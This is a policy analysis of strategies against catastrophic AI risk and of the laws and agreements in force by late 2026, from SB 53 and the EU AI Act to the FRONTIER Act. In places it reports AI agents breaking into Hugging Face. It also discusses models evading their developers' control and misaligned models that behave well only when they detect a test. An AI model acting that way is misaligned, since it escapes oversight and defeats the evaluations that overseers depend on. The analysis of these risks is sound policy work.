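The cases with little time now look the most relevant because AI has advanced so fast. For those cases, the analysis mostly recommends either a national project or a moratorium, which are close to opposites. If there is extremely little time, it offers a case for a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would otherwise have no chance to prepare for misuse.

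It also considers how easily a government could change strategy. Cooperative rules can gradually tighten into a moratorium. A national project is much harder to abandon, because by then rivals have started racing and no longer trust the country that began it. Ending a moratorium is also dangerous, because developers could make a sudden leap if chips had kept improving while research stood still.

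### Ratings that other advocates would dispute

Supporters of a national project would mainly object that the table doesn't directly rate who builds superintelligence first. Many of them fear that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to rule the world permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Barnett and Scher instead assume that it would be about equally bad for China or the United States to build superintelligence first, because neither could control it.

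A hypothetical example shows when the fear of an authoritarian victory should decide whether to race. Suppose somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and racing raises a democracy's chance of being first from 40% to 80%. Suppose also that a democratic victory is worth 1, an authoritarian one 0.2 and loss of control 0. If the winner keeps control, holding back is worth 0.52 on average (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) and racing is worth 0.84 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Racing is therefore better unless it reduces the chance of keeping control by more than about 38% in relative terms.

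If alignment is likely to work, racing might lower that chance from 90% to 80%, which is a fall of only 11%. If alignment is very hard, racing might lower it from 10% to 5%, which is a fall of half. The first democracy should race and the second should hold back, although both dislike the rival equally. The rival matters too. If an authoritarian victory counted as 0.8, racing would be a mistake if it reduced the chance of keeping control by more than about 8%. (The example ignores war, which would make racing less attractive.)

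Advocates of a national project might therefore raise the halt's lock-in rating to high, because an authoritarian state could cheat and win, and lower their own project's rating to mid. The halt would then no longer be best in every column. Even then, with the same scores as before, the national project would beat a successful halt only if lock-in counted more than twice as much as misalignment and war combined.

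Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, would dispute the strategy's high rating for war because they think governments could limit escalation. If that rating were mid, sabotage would be at least as good as the national project and light-touch regulation in every column. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to doubt sabotage's rating for loss of control. States in a standoff might train AI to favour them and work against their rivals, which could encourage the AI to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of extra time for safety research.

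Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, so they would reject both high ratings for light-touch regulation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with them, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that controlling AI without aligning it is not enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and both ratings should be low, light-touch regulation totals 6 and the halt totals 5. If enforcing a halt would also concentrate power so much that its lock-in rating should be high, the two strategies tie at 6.

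Factors the table doesn't rate could then decide between them. A halt would delay the benefits of AI, some of which might reduce catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research.

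### From beliefs to policies

Governments rarely adopt a whole strategy at once. They decide about export controls one year and open weights the next, and each decision depends on what they fear most. This table gives the policies that would make sense if each worry were the only one:

| Greatest worry | Open weights | Centralisation | Export controls | Speed | Talks with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
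| Misaligned AI | Withhold models that could speed up AI research | A few closely monitored developers | Tight on chipmaking machines, so that chips stay traceable | Slow down or stop | Essential, with inspections |
| Terrorists | Withhold models that could help with weapons | A few secure developers | Keep chips from states that arm terrorists | Give defenders time before each release | Useful for limiting proliferation |
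| A coup | Release most models | Many independent developers | Little direct effect | Slow enough for courts and parliaments to keep up | Little direct effect |
| Great-power war | Share enough to prevent large leads | No secret national project | Relax them, or trade them for inspections | Slow down together | Essential, including crisis hotlines |
| An authoritarian rival winning | Withhold anything the rival could copy | One national project, if that is faster | As tight as possible | As fast as possible | Only from a position of strength |

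Some of these policies are direct opposites. People who fear misaligned AI want to slow AI development, while those who fear an authoritarian victory want to speed it up. The risk of terrorism is a reason to withhold models, but the risk of a coup is a reason to release them. A single national project might be the surest way to beat a rival, but it might also be the easiest for a would-be dictator to capture. People worried about an authoritarian victory have reason to tighten export controls, while those worried about war have reason to loosen them.

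Even someone who is unsure which worry is greater has reason to be cautious about releasing open weights, because a developer can release a model later but can't take it back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte.

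Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a safe model does 4 units of good today or 3 after a year of testing, and releasing a dangerous one does 10 units of harm. A developer that had to make a final decision today should withhold the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 29%. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer should wait if that chance exceeds 9%. Waiting is much less valuable if the tests are unreliable, or if somebody else will soon release a similar model anyway.

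That second condition is realistic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek in China mainly release open-weight models, and that the French developer Mistral presents openness as a way for France to gain independence in AI. The paper also describes a possible compromise in which governments encourage open release up to a certain capability level and protect the most advanced models. This would satisfy most people for weaker models, but it would do little for those who fear a coup, because they worry most about exclusive access to the strongest models.

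People who worry about the same risk still disagree about export controls. Someone who wants to keep a halt to AI development possible might support them because they limit how many chips end up in places that inspectors can't reach. But Barnett and Scher warn that controls could antagonise China, push its researchers to find more efficient algorithms, and encourage it to build its own chip industry. The last two would make a later halt harder to enforce. To address this, Barnett proposes also restricting chipmaking equipment so that few countries can make advanced chips, or at the very least keeping it out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.

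### Do any measures help on every view?

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures, because neither experts nor forecasters can reliably predict how AI will develop. An ideal strategy would work in all of these futures, but most work only in some. Individual measures may work in more of them than whole strategies do.

People with very different expectations about AI already agree on several policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. They agree that governments should keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require developers to be transparent, and prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring. They also support independent audits.

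A measure that experts agree on could still be harmful, so a stricter test is whether it could make any of the pathways more dangerous.

**Reporting and whistleblower protection** come close to passing. They could reveal a misaligned model, a dangerous biological capability or an executive's plan to give a model secret loyalties. They also take little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The main risk is that the information could help someone in government who wants to seize power, or a spy who steals it. Giving legislators and independent auditors access too would reduce the first danger but give spies more opportunities.

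Someone also has to decide which models the rules cover. Winter and Bullock cite a vetoed Californian bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, but they acknowledge that this would give officials a lot of power over an important technology with less democratic accountability. People who fear a coup should want strict limits on that power.

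**Protecting model weights** helps against terrorism, theft and racing, but it can conflict with deterrence by sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States threaten anyone who steals its model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure with sanctions and diplomatic consequences. But under deterrence by sabotage, rivals feel safe partly because they can see into American projects and disable them. A developer could protect its weights while leaving its power supply open to sabotage, but rivals would still lose some of the information they get by hacking. Inspections could replace that information if both sides accepted them.

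**Tracking chips** is useful for a halt, for export controls and for deterring secret projects. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes how the same technical measures support several plans, including sabotage. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also give a few companies and governments more control over who can use AI, so restricting who may own chips is much harder to justify than recording where they are.

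Defences against disease are the most reliable choice across the pathways, because cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines work whoever released the pathogen. If one country protected only its own people, a rival might see this as preparation for an attack, so it would be safer to share these defences. They do almost nothing to prevent a coup or a nuclear war. Stronger cyberdefences also help against many attackers, but they could leave missiles as the only way to stop a rival's project.

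**Talking to rivals** has few downsides as long as the talks don't reveal how to build better models. Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their most capable systems. A list of locations could help an attacker, although satellites can already find the largest sites. Crisis hotlines carry even less risk. Preventing a war would also keep other options open, since countries at war could hardly negotiate inspections of each other's chips.

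Many of these measures would also make it easier to restrict AI later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". He argues that someone who rejects restraint, but admits that survival might require it, is in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die". Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium, but they want governments to be able to act quickly if AI turns out to be intolerably dangerous.

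Winter and Bullock disagree with Barnett about how much that requires today. They want to build expertise and collect information while imposing almost no burden on innovation. Barnett thinks the ability to stop AI is already declining, and that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 at the slow end of that range, but only three at the fast end. Governments could still find 1,100 chips after two years of gathering information, but if progress were at the fast end, they would have to start controlling chips and research before they knew whether a halt was necessary, which Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

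## Which pathways do current laws and agreements cover?

Governments have already turned some of these measures into law, mostly the ones that collect information from developers. A reasonable guess is that current rules cover misuse best, deal with loss of control mainly by making companies disclose things, and hardly touch great-power conflict. The main instruments, as of early December 2026, are:

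| Instrument | Pathways | What it requires | Binding? | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Misuse, misalignment | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Misuse, misalignment | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report | From January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, more for repeat violations |
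| Illinois's SB 315 | Misuse, misalignment | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | From January 2027 | Civil penalties |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Misuse, misalignment | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| White House Accord | Misuse, misalignment | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | No penalty |
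| Paris Call | AI safety in general | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | No | No penalty |
| Companies' own frameworks | Misuse, misalignment | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches set abilities | Only where a law requires companies to follow them | Fines under that law |
| FRONTIER Act | Misuse, misalignment | Audits, licensed evaluators, incident reports | Not yet law | Fines; emergency suspension of a model |
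| Anthropic's draft bill | Misuse, misalignment | Registered evaluators, incident reports | Not yet law | A court could block a model |
| Screening of DNA orders | Misuse | Check what customers order and who they are | Mostly not | Little or nothing |
| US chip export controls | Proliferation, military rivalry | A licence to export advanced chips | Yes | Fines, prison |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Misuse, war | No biological weapons | Yes, but without inspections | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
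| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Great-power conflict | Humans decide whether to use them | No | No penalty |

### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by keeping fairly modest promises.

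It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
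- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore explicitly covers loss of control. Its threshold of 50 people is also far below the one forecasters use, which is a tenth of humanity. A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to catch problems early. But the words "single incident" exclude gradual disempowerment, which involves no single event that looks like a disaster.

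The reporting rules are narrower than the definition. California treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in might have fallen under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful for addressing misalignment because a company's most capable system may be one it never releases.

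New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, then amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. Illinois built on both laws. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its law differs mainly in requiring independent audits. A company in California can largely judge for itself whether it has followed its framework, but from 2028 a large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an independent auditor to check.

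The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose such a risk. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that developers should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies may ignore the code if they can show another way that they comply with the Act.

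The EU also has much stronger penalties. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The guess about disclosure therefore fits the American state laws better than EU law.

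California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do not cover the military uses that matter most for war. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army put a frontier model into its missile-warning network, these laws would impose almost no requirements on that use.

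### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord covers both misuse and misalignment, because it mentions cyber, biological and chemical risks and includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

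The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should have a safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline without anyone outside it having examined a model.

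The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a "giant loophole" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord doesn't answer her question.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, is even vaguer, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed, so it does little about rivalry between them.

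Companies had made their own promises well before this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links certain model abilities to certain safeguards. For example, a company might promise tighter security and stronger filters once a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The frameworks mainly cover biology, hacking and AI that can do AI research, and their provisions on misalignment tend to be less developed. They have no comparable threshold for a model that might frighten a rival state into attacking.

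A company can also rewrite its own framework. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is when competition would make safeguards hardest to keep. SB 53 makes these frameworks somewhat more binding. A large developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days and follow the old version until it does.

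### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's, including the 50-person threshold and the wording about evading control. It adds help with cyber weapons and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

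The FRONTIER Act would treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in much more clearly than SB 53 does. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to amend the bill to include language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

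The July version would require much more than disclosure. Its duties increase with the developer's size, and the strictest apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A company that ignored a final order for its full 90 days could owe $900 million for a single continuing violation.

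The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is permissive for anyone who expects enormous benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a 1% chance of disaster, and the definition would allow it.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds are similar, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but the Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model by itself. It would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and no other federal agency or official could act instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its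 users and the public, but that the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. So the draft gives more detail on how control might be lost, but would make it harder to stop a model before that happened.

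*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out newer ones, such as pacing, that Anthropic was still trying to turn into law. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

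Both proposals would work better against misuse than against misalignment because they depend on showing that the danger is imminent. An evaluator can test whether a model gives good advice on making a virus and show the answers to an official or a judge. If a misaligned model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the evaluator has much less evidence to show. By the time there is convincing evidence, it may be too late to control the model.

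Federal proposals on state AI laws have changed quickly. The June discussion draft, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have restricted state laws for three years, and the July bill would have overridden the relevant parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. Two new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, don't override them either. None of these three has become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would also require government approval before each advanced model is released.

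### Weapons, chips and nuclear decisions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, and each must prohibit such weapons at home, so a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen is committing a serious crime in most of the world. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, and in 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance.

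Many rules guard against biological attacks, but the screening of DNA orders is currently a weak point. Screening is aimed at individuals more than states. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

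Chip export controls are much firmer, because American exporters who break them can go to prison. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, although in January 2026 it began considering some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. Amodei wants Congress to add three bills, identified by Mowshowitz, to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act would push allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would help officials find out where exported chips end up.

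These controls may make the side that falls behind more afraid, so they should not be counted as protection against great-power conflict. The two countries could agree to loosen them in exchange for inspections, but the controls were not designed for that purpose.

The agreement that deals most directly with AI and nuclear war is a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The American–Chinese statement has no means of verification, and it doesn't stop a president from relying on a wrong AI summary. It also doesn't cover the use of AI to track submarines, or attacks on a rival's data centres.

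In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could be more useful than the nuclear statement, because if escaped AI agents were found in a rival's military network, officials would at least have an agreed way to ask whose they were.

### How well does the guess hold up?

Misuse has the best coverage because older laws also apply to it. Police can arrest someone for building a biological weapon whether or not AI helped, suppliers can refuse to sell the materials, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to support the attempt. No comparable set of laws existed for software that pursues its own goals. The newer rules for AI developers treat the two risks equally. SB 53 puts help with weapons and evasion of control in the same definition and requires developers to publish a framework for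 both, and the EU's code also gives them equal treatment.

Current laws cover coups less well than terrorism, although both are misuse. A president who seized power with obedient AI might kill few people and damage little property, so the plot could fall outside the American definitions. The exclusion for lawful federal activity might also exempt the early stages, while the president's orders still looked legal. Constitutions forbid coups, but AI could replace the people who enforce that ban.

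Rules on loss of control mostly require disclosure, partly because nobody knew what else to require. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency first, to collect evidence for stricter laws later. He now wants compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Starting with transparency was sensible at the time, but evidence about a misaligned system may arrive too late for lawmakers to act on it.

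There is also a simpler political explanation. Disclosure is a small burden on companies, which had already written most of the documents. Disclosure rules therefore have far fewer opponents than a rule that could delay a major release.

Great-power conflict is different because governments would have to restrain themselves, and no court can reliably fine a nuclear power the way a government can fine a company. Armed forces keep their best systems secret, and an inspector who could check those systems might also learn how to defeat them. The departments that write rules for AI companies rarely plan for nuclear war. A commerce department that can license evaluators, for example, has no authority over the weapons on submarines.

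### Could older diplomacy fill the gap?

One view is that the methods countries have developed over decades to prevent war would also apply to a war over AI. The United Nations Charter already prohibits one state from bombing another's data centre. Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on what started the dispute, and a hotline between leaders is useful whether a false alarm came from a faulty chip or a language model. On this view, a separate treaty on AI would mostly repeat existing rules, and negotiating one could distract diplomats from arms control that has a record of working.

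The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for limiting technology that threatens a country's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences because a country with good enough defences might be tempted to strike first. A similar agreement might limit AI systems that track missile submarines, without either side having to accept that superintelligence is near.

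This argument is right about the last stages of a crisis. Clear communication and arsenals that can survive a first strike would reduce the danger from nearly every cause of war, including AI. But the argument relies on institutions that are in poor condition. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China never joined either treaty. It warned the United States before a long-range missile test in 2024, but no standing agreement required it to.

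Older arms control also relied on inspectors counting objects such as missile silos and launchers. A submarine-tracking program is harder to monitor this way because it can run on ordinary servers and improve quickly. Inspectors could count a country's chips, but they would learn little from that about whether its software can find submarines.

The Charter also does not solve the commitment problem, because a treaty promise is worth least once one side has a decisive advantage. Existing diplomacy might stop a frightened government from launching an attack because of a mistake, but it offers much less to a government that correctly understands its rival's lead and sees no way to live safely with it.
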